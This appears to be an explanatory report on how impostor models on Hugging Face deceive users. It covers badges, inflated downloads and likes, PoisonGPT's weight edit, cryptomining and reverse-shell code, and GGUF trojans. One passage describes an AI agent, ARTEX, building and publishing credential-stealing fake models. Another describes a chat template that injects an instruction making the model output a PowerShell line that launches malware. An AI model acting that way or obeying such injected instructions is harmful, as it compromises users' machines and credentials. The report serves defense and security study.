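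Anyone can buy an unused domain for a few dollars a year. An impostor could register one that resembles a laboratory's, open an organization with a similar name and truthfully apply for the badge as the domain's owner. A reviewer would probably notice an imitation of OpenAI but might miss one of a small laboratory they had never heard of. The Martinomics profile, which there is no reason to suspect, shows that an organization can qualify without being famous or having published models.

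A reader therefore has to check the domain as well as the badge, and know which domain the laboratory really uses. This can be as hard as judging the namespace, because a reader who finds `facebook-llama` plausible as an account name may find it just as plausible as a web address. Large companies also own many domains, and the badge does not show that the one Hugging Face checked is the company's main one.

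The badge also proves nothing about the files, because it belongs to the organization and stays in place whatever the members upload. Hugging Face says that members of a free organization join with their personal accounts and that everyone has access to everything. Jiang, Synovic and colleagues point out that any member with write permission can modify any of the organization's models. An attacker who stole such a member's access token could replace the weights of a well-known model, and visitors would still see the badge.

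The domain setting may increase this risk. A university's domain can cover tens of thousands of email addresses, and under the 2024 instructions anyone with one could join the university's organization. The damage a dishonest member could do depends on the permissions that new members receive. The User Approval setting closes this route, but only organizations on a paid plan can use it.

People sometimes expect the badge to prove more than it can. In one public request, someone asked Hugging Face to verify Alibaba's Qwen organization, saying that verification ensures users download authentic models. The request still contained template text, including a blank for the number of downloads and a reminder to confirm the contact address with an official source, which suggests that the writer was an admirer of Qwen rather than an Alibaba employee.

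It is unclear whether Hugging Face acted on the request, but an outsider could not have completed the process, because only someone with access to Qwen's settings can enter a domain there. Qwen's account has a "Team" label, which shows only that the account is on a paid plan.

### How GitHub and Roboflow verify organizations

The code-sharing site GitHub has a similar badge, and its guide *Verifying or approving a domain for your organization* explains more fully how an organization earns it. An owner adds a record to the domain's DNS settings, the public entries that tell other computers where to find a website or deliver its mail. GitHub displays the badge once it finds the record. The website and email address on the organization's profile must also match the domain.

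Editing DNS settings is a stricter test than having an email address at the domain, because most employees have company email but very few can change the company's DNS. In its forum reply, Hugging Face refers to "email domain" verification. If an address at the domain is enough to start the process, an ordinary employee could get a badge for an organization the company never approved. Such an organization would not be an impostor in the usual sense, but its models might not be official.

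GitHub's matching rule also lets readers be sure that the web address on a verified profile belongs to the verified domain. Hugging Face's 2024 instructions contain no such rule. On the DeepSeek and Martinomics profiles, the badge appears next to the organization's own web address, so the address and the verified domain may well match in practice.

GitHub lets the owner delete the DNS record once the badge is visible. The badge therefore shows that the organization controlled the domain on the day of the check. A company that later goes out of business may let its domain expire, and somebody else can then buy it.

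Roboflow, which runs a hub for computer-vision models and datasets, relied more on human judgment, according to its March 2023 description of its badge. An organization emailed the support team from the address linked to its account and explained what it hoped to achieve by becoming verified. Paying customers could ask their account manager instead. Verified organizations could appear on Roboflow's homepage, so the badge was partly promotional. "Verified" can therefore refer to quite different checks on GitHub, Roboflow and other sites.

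### How many organizations have a badge

The only published count is an old one by Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, who scraped Hugging Face's organization pages and found the badge on 199 of 6,243 (3.19%). They concluded that because so few organizations are verified, users cannot tell whether an unverified one is legitimate.

The number of organizations has since grown about 64-fold, to more than 400,000 by August 2026, according to Hugging Face. To keep the verified share at 3.19%, the company would have had to verify almost 13,000 of them. The share today could be higher or lower.

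A low share of verified organizations is unsurprising and not necessarily a failure, because many organizations on Hugging Face are classes, hackathon teams or hobbyist groups with no domain to verify and few imitators. The share among famous laboratories matters more for a study of impersonation, and it is clearly much higher.

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), an audit of software licences, has a table of verified Hugging Face organizations ranked by followers. The table includes Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, NVIDIA, Apple, Stability AI and Meta's main research account. Counting DeepSeek as well, at least nine of the 20 most-followed organizations have the badge. Those 20 include two online courses and a chat community.

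Nine is a minimum, because the audit listed only organizations whose models or datasets were in its own sample. Qwen and DeepSeek are both missing from the table, yet DeepSeek's profile had the badge by June 2026. An organization's absence from the table is therefore weak evidence that it has no badge.

### What a missing badge tells a user

The share of genuine organizations with a badge determines how suspicious a missing one should be. Call this share *v*, and suppose for now that no impostor has a badge. A genuine organization then lacks the badge with probability 1 − *v*, and an impostor always lacks it. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, seeing no badge multiplies the odds that the account is an impostor by

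1 / (1 − *v*).

With the 2023 share of 3.19%, a missing badge raises the odds that an organization is an impostor by a factor of about 1.03, so it is almost useless as a warning. If 90% of genuine organizations have a badge, the factor is 10.

How much this changes the probability depends on how suspicious the user already was. The table gives two starting points. In the first, one in 100 accounts like the one the user is looking at is an impostor. In the second, the user has other reasons for doubt and puts the chance at 50%. The 45% in the middle row is nine of the top 20, and the 90% is an assumption.

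| Genuine organizations with a badge | Factor | Chance of an impostor, starting from 1% | Chance of an impostor, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.19% | 1.03 | 1.03% | 51% |
| 45% | 1.8 | 1.8% | 65% |
| 90% | 10 | 9% | 91% |

Even with a factor of 10, an account that nobody had reason to suspect has a 9% chance of being fake. Most such accounts are honest, but that risk is far too high for someone about to run the account's code on a work computer.

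The right value of *v* is the one for the account's supposed owner. If a page is presented as OpenAI's and the user knows OpenAI has a badge, the share for all organizations no longer matters. Someone who visited `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` could have looked up the `openai` profile and seen the badge. A second, unverified account offering the same model in OpenAI's name would have been very suspicious.

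This comparison is less conclusive for companies with several accounts. A badge on Meta's `facebook` account does not guarantee one on `meta-llama`. A genuine research team's new account may also lack a badge while it awaits review.

A missing badge does not help identify impostors who pose as hobbyists, as `anthfu` and `Mir2k` did. Genuine volunteers mostly publish from personal accounts, and the badge is for organizations, so *v* is close to zero and the factor is close to 1. An impostor can therefore pose as a hobbyist to avoid questions about a missing badge.

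The assumption that no impostor has a badge may also be too generous. Wood's fake organizations had none, and Protect AI's complaint about overlooked badges implies that the squatters it found had none either. But a patient attacker could try to verify a lookalike domain. If a share *w* of impostors succeeded, the factor for a missing badge would fall to (1 − *w*) / (1 − *v*), and a visible badge would multiply the odds of an impostor by *w* / *v* instead of by zero. With *w* at 20% and *v* at 90%, a missing badge would still raise the odds eightfold, but a visible one would only cut them to a little over a fifth of their previous level. A user can recover most of the lost certainty by checking that the domain belongs to the laboratory.

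### Whether people and programs notice it

In 2024, Protect AI complained that programs could not detect the badge and that people could easily overlook its absence on the website.

Protect AI's complaint about people is plausible, though the company offered no measurements. A missing badge is harder to notice than a warning, and Hugging Face describes the badge as part of the organization's page, which a visitor to a model's page may never open. Wood's experience with fake organizations also supports the complaint.

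Hugging Face also puts a "Verified" badge on individual changes to a repository. According to its *2024 Security Feature Highlights*, a change gets the badge if its cryptographic signature matches a key in the author's profile. An impostor can get the badge by adding a key to their own profile and signing their changes with it. A hurried visitor could easily mistake the badge in the repository's history for approval of the organization.

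The complaint about programs was somewhat overstated even in 2024. Jiang, Synovic and colleagues had already used a program to read the badge from the web pages, and Protect AI advertised in the same post that its product, Guardian, could screen for verified organizations. But developers lacked a simple, supported way to check an organization's verification status from a program.

In October 2025, version 0.36.0 of `huggingface_hub`, the software library many programs use to fetch models, added a function that returns basic facts about an organization. In the example Hugging Face published with the release, these include the organization's name, its numbers of members and models, and an `is_verified` field, which is either true or false. A developer can now write a program that takes the namespace from a model's address, looks up this field and stops if it is false.

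The example does not include the domain that Hugging Face checked, so a program that accepts every verified organization would accept both Martinomics and OpenAI, along with any impostor that had verified a lookalike domain. A person can at least read the web address on the profile and judge whether it is the right one.

The lookup is also a separate step. The release notes do not mention making downloads depend on it, so a developer who wants the check should expect to add it. Few may do so, judging by a study of ordinary software packages. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) tested whether AI assistants look at publishers' trust signals when installing research software. Some assistants opened such a signal, but none ran a command to verify anything. One model that ran on the researchers' own computer opened no signals in 1,200 trials.

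More expensive models were no more reliable. Whether an assistant checked a signal depended on its harness, the program that gives the model its tools. The study recommends building a verification step into the harness instead of relying on the model to check unprompted. The trials did not involve model hubs, but there is no obvious reason to expect an assistant that skips the checks for a software package to look up `is_verified` before fetching a model.

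Hugging Face's Enterprise Plus plan for large companies lets an administrator list, by name, the public models and organizations that employees can reach from the company's network. The badge can help the administrator choose the right account when drawing up the list. Once the administrator has approved `openai` by name, they don't need the badge when an employee requests a model.

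## How download counts, likes and ranking steer users

Most Hugging Face users have no administrator to approve models for them. They choose among more than three million repositories. Hugging Face shows them each model's downloads over the past 30 days and its total likes, along with a list of trending models. The fake `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` topped that list in May 2026.

### What counts as a download

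Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the hub measures downloads by counting requests for certain "query files". The default is `config.json`, the model's configuration file, though some software libraries specify a different file. A model can consist of dozens of files, so counting every file would count one person many times.

Every request for a query file adds one to the count, even if it fetches no content. Loading software often sends a HEAD request, which returns details about a file but not the file itself, to check whether the copy on the user's disk is current. A server that loads the same model 50 times a day could therefore add about 1,500 downloads a month after fetching the model only once.

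The hub counts each GGUF file as a separate download, because each one is usually a complete model. Many GGUF repositories offer the same model in several sizes, so someone who downloads a repository with ten of these files adds ten to its count. Hugging Face acknowledges the double counting but points out that most people download only one file.

Hugging Face's documentation already contained these rules in October 2024, and a reply in a June 2026 forum thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, describes them the same way.

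The download count therefore measures requests rather than people. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*, a guide for organizations on paid plans, confirms that download figures "are not deduplicated by user", so a hundred requests from one person count the same as one request each from a hundred people.

To tell these apart, an organization needs a record of individual requests, which Hugging Face sells as an add-on to its Enterprise Plus plan. The record shows whether each request was a HEAD request and includes a scrambled version of the user's account ID, or of their IP address if they weren't logged in. An organization can get this record only for its own repositories, so someone deciding whether to trust a stranger's model can't see how many people its download count represents.

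The IP addresses in the record also show that people can download models without logging in, so an impostor can raise a download count without opening extra accounts.

The count can also miss real use, so a low number is weak evidence that a model is unpopular. In the forum thread *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, an uploader complained that people were downloading a model but its count did not change. The uploader then added an unrelated dummy `config.yaml` file, and the hub counted requests for it. According to a reply in another thread, *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?*, models that people use can show no downloads because nobody's software requests a file that the hub counts.

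Even the totals for famous models are approximate. In June 2026, a user who recorded them every day noticed that some all-time totals were falling, which should never happen. The figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro dropped from 6,692,783 to 5,999,035 in five days, a loss of 10.4%. A Hugging Face employee replied that the team knew about the issue and was working on it.

### Why datasets are harder to inflate

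Hugging Face uses a stricter rule to count dataset downloads. According to its *Datasets Download Stats*, all the files that one IP address fetches from a dataset within five minutes count as one download.

Under this rule, one address can add at most 12 downloads an hour, or 216 in 18 hours. The fake Privacy Filter showed about 244,000 downloads in less than 18 hours. An attacker would need more than 1,100 addresses sending requests continuously to give a dataset that many. Under the rule for models, one computer could reach the same figure by requesting one small file about four times a second, unless Hugging Face limited or discarded its requests.

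The dataset rule also miscounts, because it treats colleagues who share an office connection as one user and an attacker with enough money can rent thousands of addresses. It still makes inflating the count more expensive. Hugging Face does not explain in either guide why it treats models differently.

### What likes add

Likes are harder to fake than downloads because an impostor who wants hundreds of likes needs hundreds of accounts, though opening an account is easy.

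Likes are also rare, so a few are enough to make a repository stand out. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected data on all public models on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026. Of these, 967,002 were at least six months old and at least 300 mebibytes in size, which excluded most repositories without real model files. Only 66,909 of the remaining models had two or more likes, so about 93% had one or none.

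Wu and colleagues compared the ranking of those 66,909 models by likes with their ranking by downloads. The correlation was 0.36, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. Many models are therefore popular by one measure but not the other, partly because programs download models automatically, whereas people use likes to show appreciation.

A user who sees that a model has many downloads and likes might reasonably take the two counts as independent evidence that the model is good. This works for honest repositories, but an impostor can inflate both counts.

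### What is known about trending and search order

In June 2026, Hugging Face's models page listed 2,977,069 models, sorted by "Trending". This appears to be the default order, so visitors who don't change it see trending models first. A new model can get onto the trending list much sooner than it could climb a ranking by total likes, which older models have had years to collect.

Hugging Face does not seem to have published the formula for its "Trending" sort. In the forum thread *What Factors Determine the "Trending" Sort on Hugging Face Models?*, a user asked whether the order depended on recent downloads, updates, likes or something else. The only person who replied, who was not an employee, guessed that the method was "probably not publicized". In *Search "Trending" models in HfApi*, someone asked a similar question and was given a URL that programs can use to fetch the list, but no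 definition of "trending".

The hub's trending data has included the number of likes each repository received in the past week, which suggests that recent likes affect the trending ranking. But outsiders don't know how much weight these likes carry, whether downloads count, or whether Hugging Face ignores likes from suspicious accounts. There also appears to be no public explanation of how the hub orders search results for a model's name.

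A place on the trending list does not mean that Hugging Face has tested the entry. In a forum thread called *Trending*, a user described trying all eight trending Spaces (apps that people host on Hugging Face). About six failed, although all eight had plenty of likes. This was one person's test in one week, but it shows that people can like an app that doesn't work for the next visitor.

Visitors and programs can also sort models by downloads or likes. Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* includes an example that fetches the five most downloaded datasets, and the library can sort models the same way. A developer can therefore write a program that chooses a model by download count alone, taking the most downloaded match for a search.

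### How people say they choose models

The best direct evidence comes from 12 interviews that Jiang and colleagues published in 2023. Almost all the interviewees stressed popularity. One said that a model with "lots of downloads" could be a good place to start, and another said that popular models tend to be well maintained. Most used popularity to choose between models of the same design because they saw it as a sign that others trusted a model.

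The 12 interviewees worried more about poor models than about dangerous ones. Ten complained of missing information and nine of models that performed worse than their makers claimed, but only three mentioned security or privacy risks. Interviewees described downloading a few candidates, adapting them to their own task and comparing the results. This is a sensible way to choose among legitimate models, but malicious code in any of them may do harm before the comparison begins.

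The interviewees were experienced, since the researchers had contacted the users who had uploaded the most models. Beginners may depend even more on popularity because they have less to judge a model by, but the interviews can't show this.

In *All models on Hugging Face, sorted by downloads* (2023), the software developer Simon Willison called the download ranking a reasonably good guide to which models are easiest to run on one's own computer. This makes sense for genuine models, because developers often write instructions and tools for the popular ones first.

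Published advice on choosing a model also recommends looking at downloads and likes. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) describes downloads as a sign of how widely people have adopted a model, and likes as a sign that users appreciate its quality or reliability. It acknowledges that likes are subjective and recommends considering them alongside downloads, trends and scores on standard tests.

Checking a model's likes, downloads and trending rank together offers little protection against an impostor, because one attacker can fake the likes and downloads and may get the rank as a result. If the attacker has also copied the model card, it will show the genuine model's test scores.

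*Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) advises against choosing a model by popularity alone. In its example, a model that classifies German text as positive or negative ranked 12th by downloads but 266th by performance on one of the test sets. This warning is about the quality of genuine models, and the popularity figures for a fake model deserve even less trust.

*What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024) reports that the 1,000 most popular models had much better documentation than the 1,000 least popular. Wu and colleagues found that popular models had longer model cards, more code examples, and more links to GitHub and research papers. They also trained a program to tell popular models from unpopular ones using features like these, along with the number of files and the model's size. Given one model from the top 10% by downloads and one from the bottom 80%, the program would rank the popular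 one higher about 86% of the time.

These results don't show that a good card makes a model popular, because famous laboratories attract users anyway and also have the resources to write thorough documentation. When Jiang and colleagues collected their data, the ninth most downloaded model on Hugging Face had no model card, yet it had 6.9 million downloads a month.

For an impostor, it hardly matters whether detailed model cards attract users or simply come with popularity. Copying a famous laboratory's card gives the impostor's page the length, code examples and links that users expect from popular models, which makes high download and like counts easier to believe.

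### The figures of the fake Privacy Filter

The fake Privacy Filter reached first place on the trending list in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer considered these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated".

The 244,000 downloads over 18 hours average about 3.8 per second. If each had come from a different person, they would equal almost 2% of the 13 million users Hugging Face had in 2025. A day-old copy in an unknown account would be less likely to attract that much interest than a famous new model.

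HiddenLayer's strongest published evidence concerns the likes. It sorted the 667 accounts by the form of their usernames:

| Form of username | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First name, hyphen, last name and three digits | 504 | 75.6% |
| Adjective, noun and four digits | 153 | 22.9% |
| Anything else | 10 | 1.5% |

Of the accounts, 657 (98.5%) had names that followed one of two patterns a program could easily generate. Hundreds of strangers are unlikely to choose the same format independently and then like the same new repository within a day. The pattern doesn't prove that any single account was fake, since a real person might also choose a name and three digits. Some of these accounts also followed the malicious user `anthfu`, which is further evidence that the accounts were coordinated.

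HiddenLayer did not publish a similar breakdown of the downloads, and outsiders could not have made one without the record of individual requests. The evidence that the download count was inflated is therefore less direct, and consists of how fast the count rose, the fake likes, and the small number of liking accounts that looked real. If only the ten accounts with other kinds of names were genuine, the repository had one genuine like for every 24,400 downloads.

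Some coverage treated the download count as a number of victims. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) reported that the malware had reached an estimated 244,000 users who had run the repository's loader script. This is wrong even if the count was not inflated, because a download is a request for a file, one person can make many requests, and downloading a repository does not run its script. The real number of victims could be anywhere from a handful to many thousands. Hugging Face could narrow the range from its own records, but it does not appear to have published such an analysis.

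### Whether false popularity brings real visitors

False popularity could reinforce itself. Fake likes and downloads push a repository up the rankings, where real people notice it. Some of them download or like it, which helps keep it there.

The Privacy Filter case is good evidence that false popularity can raise a repository's rank. So few of the accounts that liked it looked real that genuine likes are unlikely to explain its first place. But the ranking formula is secret, so nobody outside Hugging Face can say whether the likes, the downloads or something else put it there. The case also doesn't show how often the method works, because HiddenLayer found the repository when it was already trending, and nobody seems to have counted the fake repositories that had false likes but still ranked low.

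There is much less evidence that real people then visited the page because of its rank. A Reddit user reportedly found the malware, so at least one person probably reached the page, but there are no published figures on how many people visited or how they got there.

It is unknown how many more people choose an impostor because it ranks highly, or how many avoid it because it has no verification badge. Researchers could find out by building an imitation hub, showing volunteers the same models with randomly assigned ranks, likes and badges, and recording which ones they choose. No such experiment on a model hub appears to have been published.

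The closest evidence comes from GitHub, where users can give a repository a star, the equivalent of a like. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched five and a half years of public activity for signs of fake stars. One sign was an account that starred a single repository and did almost nothing else. The other was a group of at least 50 accounts that starred the same ten or more repositories, with at least 25 of the accounts starring each one within 30 days. Such groups form because sellers, who usually offer stars in batches of 50 or 100, use the same accounts for many customers.

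The researchers found about six million suspected fake stars and 18,617 repositories that had probably run a campaign to collect them. In July 2024, nearly 17% of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars that month had run such a campaign. The method cannot prove that a particular star is fake, but about 90% of the 18,617 repositories had since disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. Judging by their names, most of the missing repositories had probably offered malware disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency tools.

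Only 78 of the 18,617 repositories in these campaigns (0.42%) appeared on GitHub's trending page. The records covered just five programming languages, so the true number is probably higher, but He and colleagues concluded that GitHub's ranking method filters out most superficially popular repositories. It is unknown whether Hugging Face's method works as well, and the Privacy Filter case suggests it may not.

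He and colleagues also measured whether fake stars attract real ones. They compared the real stars that repositories gained each month with the real and fake stars they had gained earlier, allowing for lasting differences between repositories. By their estimates, a repository that doubles the fake stars it gains in one month can expect about 5% more real stars the next month and 2% more the month after. Doubling its real stars goes with about 29% more the next month. Doubling its total of older fake stars, however, goes with about 3% fewer new real stars.

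These results suggest that false popularity attracts a little real attention for a short time. The data are observational, so other differences between repositories could explain the results. For example, an owner who buys stars may also neglect the project, which would put people off later. The calculation also requires several months of data, but 84% of the repositories with campaigns were active for less than ten days. It therefore mostly describes longer-lived projects whose owners wanted to look successful. Someone spreading malware may need only a day or two of attention, so a decline three months later would not matter to them.

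More recent attacks suggest that criminals still find stars useful. In late November 2026, InsiderLLM's *Fake 'Local AI' Repos on GitHub Trending* described nine GitHub repositories that posed as Windows versions of popular AI tools and models, including Qwen and DeepSeek-R1. New accounts had published them within two hours. InsiderLLM, a small site about running AI on home computers, said that bought stars carried such fakes onto GitHub's popular lists. One warning sign was a repository with hundreds of stars but no watchers, the users who ask GitHub to notify them of changes.

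A much larger campaign used both Hugging Face and GitHub. On 1 December 2026, The Hacker News reported in *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* that the security company JFrog had found 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces linked to 1,559 GitHub repositories. They offered video game cheats, not AI models, and at least one led to a program that stole passwords. The GitHub accounts had given each other about 340,000 stars, or roughly 200 per repository.

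The attackers controlled enough accounts to supply these stars themselves, so they did not need to buy any. The stars made a repository only a few days old look as though other people had tried it. Unlike the Privacy Filter's likes, they did not have to raise its rank to be useful, because visitors who followed a link from a Space to GitHub had already found it. JFrog did not establish how many people the stars persuaded, and it counted pages and repositories, not infected computers.

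The GitHub accounts dated from mid-November, but the 175 accounts behind the Spaces were older, and some appeared to have been stolen. Likes from stolen accounts would be much harder to recognize as fake than those on the fake Privacy Filter, because the accounts would have ordinary names and a real history.

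## What impostor repositories contain

The harm an impostor repository does depends on what its files change and when they take effect. Altered weights change the model's answers, perhaps on only one subject, so nobody may notice until someone asks about it. Malicious code can run while the model is loading. During a conversation, a tampered chat template adds text that the user never sees. The fake Privacy Filter instead relied on victims running a malicious script themselves.

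### PoisonGPT

The main public case of an impostor repository with altered weights is a July 2023 demonstration by the company Mithril Security. It edited an open model to falsely name Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon, then uploaded the model to Hugging Face under a name that imitated the original laboratory's.

In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin explain how they altered a copy of GPT-J-6B, a six-billion-weight model from EleutherAI, and describe a hypothetical victim. A school that wants a history chatbot chooses GPT-J-6B but loads the altered copy. Its students then get a false answer from a chatbot that is otherwise no worse than the original.

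The edit used a published method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). A language model contains large tables of weights, each of which turns one pattern of numbers into another. ROME finds the pattern that represents a subject, in this case "first man who landed on the moon", and changes one table so that this pattern leads to a new answer. The change is the product of a single column and a single row of numbers, and ROME chooses it to affect the table's output for other patterns as little as possible. In GPT-J, the table holds about 1% of the model's weights.

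Huynh and Hardouin compared the altered model with the original on ToxiGen, which tests whether a model recognizes hateful statements. Accuracy differed by only 0.1%, and they concluded that such tests can hardly detect an edit like theirs. They are probably right, but this result is weak evidence because ToxiGen has no questions about the moon. A general knowledge test would have been better, though even then one wrong answer in 1,000 questions would lower the score by only 0.1 percentage points.

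The impersonation took much less skill. Huynh and Hardouin left the "h" out of EleutherAI's name and uploaded the model under `EleuterAI`. Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) reports that the page warned visitors it did not belong to the real EleutherAI and was only for research. The warning did not mention the false answer, so a visitor who read it would have known the account was unofficial but could still have trusted the model.

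The repository had more than 40 downloads before Hugging Face disabled it for breaking its terms of service. Some of those downloads may have been Mithril's own tests. Daniel Huynh, Mithril's chief executive, told Vice that the people who downloaded the model probably knew about the alteration and wanted to study it.

Mithril had been in contact with Hugging Face before the upload but had not said it would publish the model there. According to Huynh and Hardouin, Hugging Face disabled the repository because the two had publicly admitted that the model was malicious. The two then directed anyone who wanted to test it to a copy under Mithril's own namespace, `mithril-security`. The altered weights therefore stayed on the hub, but no longer under a name that imitated EleutherAI's.

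Brigitte Tousignant, Hugging Face's head of communications, told Vice that intentionally deceptive content violated the company's policy. Tousignant agreed that the origin of models and data was a key issue and that current ways of examining a model can miss important parts of its behavior, but described Mithril's framing as an advertisement. Mithril was about to launch AICert, a tool meant to prove which data and code had produced a model.

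### The objection about user error

Huynh and Hardouin themselves raised the objection that the false name in their demonstration works only if the user makes a mistake. They wrote that defending against it "isn't difficult" because the user has to forget the "h", and only EleutherAI's administrators can upload to the real namespace. Huynh also told Vice that people were highly unlikely to have dropped the letter by accident and used the model unknowingly.

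They answered that the attack doesn't need a false name. They listed impersonation as an optional step and suggested that a government or a large malicious organization could get a poisoned model to the top of Hugging Face's ranking of language models by test scores. They also didn't think that publishing the training data and code would solve the problem. Randomness in hardware and software makes it practically impossible to reproduce exactly the same weights, and retraining a large model would often cost too much anyway.

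This answer explains why altered weights could be dangerous under any name, but not whether the name `EleuterAI` would have fooled anyone. A better reply is that people who click or copy an address can be fooled by overlooking the missing "h", without making the typo themselves.

PoisonGPT showed that two people could alter a well-known model and publish it under a lookalike name without the hub stopping them. It is poor evidence that the deception works on real users, because the page carried a warning and nobody is known to have believed it was EleutherAI's.

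### Fake Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency

The criminal campaigns documented so far mostly used code, which can make money for attackers as soon as it runs. In autumn 2026, Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven Hugging Face accounts. The repositories posed as small test versions of Qwen2, according to Antipov, and came in two waves, the first in September.

The attacker hoped to reach people who use the programs Xinference or GPUStack to run models on servers with graphics cards. Graphics cards can also mine some cryptocurrencies, which makes these servers worth hijacking. A small model is a natural choice for an administrator who only wants to check that a new server works.

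If the user had turned on the `trust_remote_code` setting, the repository's Python code ran before any model loaded, so the attack did not depend on a software flaw. The most popular repository, `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny`, contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner disguised as a Linux system process, restarted it whenever it stopped, and removed other miners from the machine.

Some versions also opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's computer. The attacker later published a version that could break out of a container, the isolated environment in which many servers run programs, and take over the server.

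A careful user could have noticed that these models should not require `trust_remote_code`. Transformers has built-in support for Qwen2, so an ordinary Qwen2 model doesn't need custom code. Requiring the setting unnecessarily is a better warning sign than the setting alone.

By 28 October, the malicious models had more than 32,000 downloads, 28,412 of them for `qwen2-tiny`. Pluto cautioned that the number of downloads is not the number of infected servers. It estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 in the cryptocurrency Pearl. That is roughly 16 cents per download, which suggests that few downloads led to much mining, though the attacker may have had other wallets. Pluto also saw nine machines, apparently from one computing cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator intervened.

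Pluto thinks the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. It cites code comments in simplified Chinese, control servers rented from Alibaba Cloud, and the hours when the attacker was active. This evidence is suggestive, but Pluto has not identified anyone.

Hugging Face's automatic checks, which include scanners from Protect AI and JFrog, did not detect the threat. Antipov says the scanners looked for known malware and dangerous file formats but did not recognize what the Python code would do. Pluto discovered the first wave because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account.

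An earlier fake Qwen2 model, `LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model`, carried its malicious code in a pickle file, so the code could run without `trust_remote_code`. It opened a reverse shell to a rented server in Singapore. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* reports that the model had 108 downloads in the three days before its discovery on 30 March 2026. Every scanner on the hub had either reported no issue or not yet finished, apparently because the attacker had used an old PyTorch file format that the scanners could not read.

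This repository had no real weights either. Its configuration file described a 24-layer language model. The advisory estimated that such a model would need about 300 megabytes, but the supposed weights file was only 10.2 kilobytes. Checking the file size would have exposed the repository without analyzing the code.

### An AI agent that published fake models

On 24 November 2026, a new account published `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, which was presented as a Llama model but was a program for stealing access keys. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested it. The agent was ARTEX, which uses a language model, here OpenAI's GPT-5.4, to carry out cyberattacks. Someone was directing the agent, but ThreatRoundup reports that nobody has identified that person.

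The malicious code could run from Python files that needed `trust_remote_code` or from two pickle files. The chat template also tried to escape the sandbox in which templates normally run. PyTorch 2.6 and later block the pickle files by default, and Transformers blocks the template. Some server programs run templates without a sandbox, so the escape could have worked there.

Once running, the program collected keys and settings from the server and uploaded them to a Hugging Face repository that the attacker controlled. A company watching its network would have seen only connections to Hugging Face, which are normal on a machine that downloads models.

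Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the code on its own machine. The test published the agent's OpenAI key, database password and task list. The leaked data showed that the agent was also running a phishing server to trick people into giving away their login details.

The account then uploaded nine malformed repositories to test another way of running code. Five hours after the first model, it published `mistral-7b-utterance` under a new account name. The repository was named after a model from the French company Mistral. It had no weights and therefore no pickle file to scan, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Its code searched for folders and database settings that seemed to belong to one platform for running models, so the agent may have had a specific target.

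Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that the program had sent back data from a real victim. The campaign failed, and the agent leaked its own keys, a mistake an experienced criminal would probably have avoided. Still, only a few hours after its first fake model, the agent produced a second that drew no warning. If others can do the same, hubs that remove fakes one at a time will have more of them to handle.

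### Code that ran although the user had forbidden it

The mining campaign and the ARTEX agent could run their Python files only if users turned on `trust_remote_code`. A flaw, CVE-2026-4372, let a model run code with the setting off. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* traces the problem to a single field that an attacker could add to a model's configuration file. Loading the model with the ordinary command then started the attack without any warning.

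INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, explains that the field contained the address of a second repository, which the attacker controlled. Transformers downloaded Python code from there and ran it with all the user's permissions. Someone who inspected only the first repository would therefore have found an address in a configuration file but no malicious program.

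Pluto Security says the flaw affected Transformers versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x, and only on computers that also had `kernels`, an add-on package that fetches fast code for graphics cards. INCIBE lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto's range is probably more accurate because the company identified the release that introduced the flaw.

Pluto reported the problem to Hugging Face in February 2026, and version 5.3.0 fixed it on 4 March. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) covered the public disclosure in June. Pluto estimated that vulnerable versions were downloaded 232 million times in the six months before the fix. The number of exposed machines must be far smaller, since many of those downloads were automatic reinstallations and the flaw could not be exploited without `kernels`.

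Neither campaign appears to have used this flaw, but it means users of an affected version cannot rely on the setting to protect them. Even version 5.3.0 still has the separate consent flaw that the CERT Coordination Center described.

### Chat templates and programs hidden in GGUF files

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned every public model repository on Hugging Face for malicious chat templates and data hidden in GGUF files. The scan read 572,184 chat templates without running them. It found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, `Mir2k` and `timdedid`. The models had 2,428 downloads in total by the next day.

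The two `Mir2k` models contained a Windows trojan, a malicious program disguised as something harmless. It came after the weights in the file, so the models loaded and answered normally, and a user who tried one had no reason to suspect it. `qwen2-tiny` was less well disguised because it had no model to run.

Loading the model or chatting with it did not start the trojan, so the attacker used the chat template to get the user to start it. The template added a message in French that told the model to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the command language built into Windows. If the user copied and ran that line, it extracted the trojan from the model file on their disk and started it.

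The attacker uploaded the trojan before adding the instruction that leads users to start it. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, notes that `Mir2k` uploaded the files with harmless templates on 22 and 24 November and replaced the templates on 26 November. A person who inspected a template before then would have found nothing wrong. Anyone who downloaded a file in that period still has the trojan on their computer, but not the instruction.

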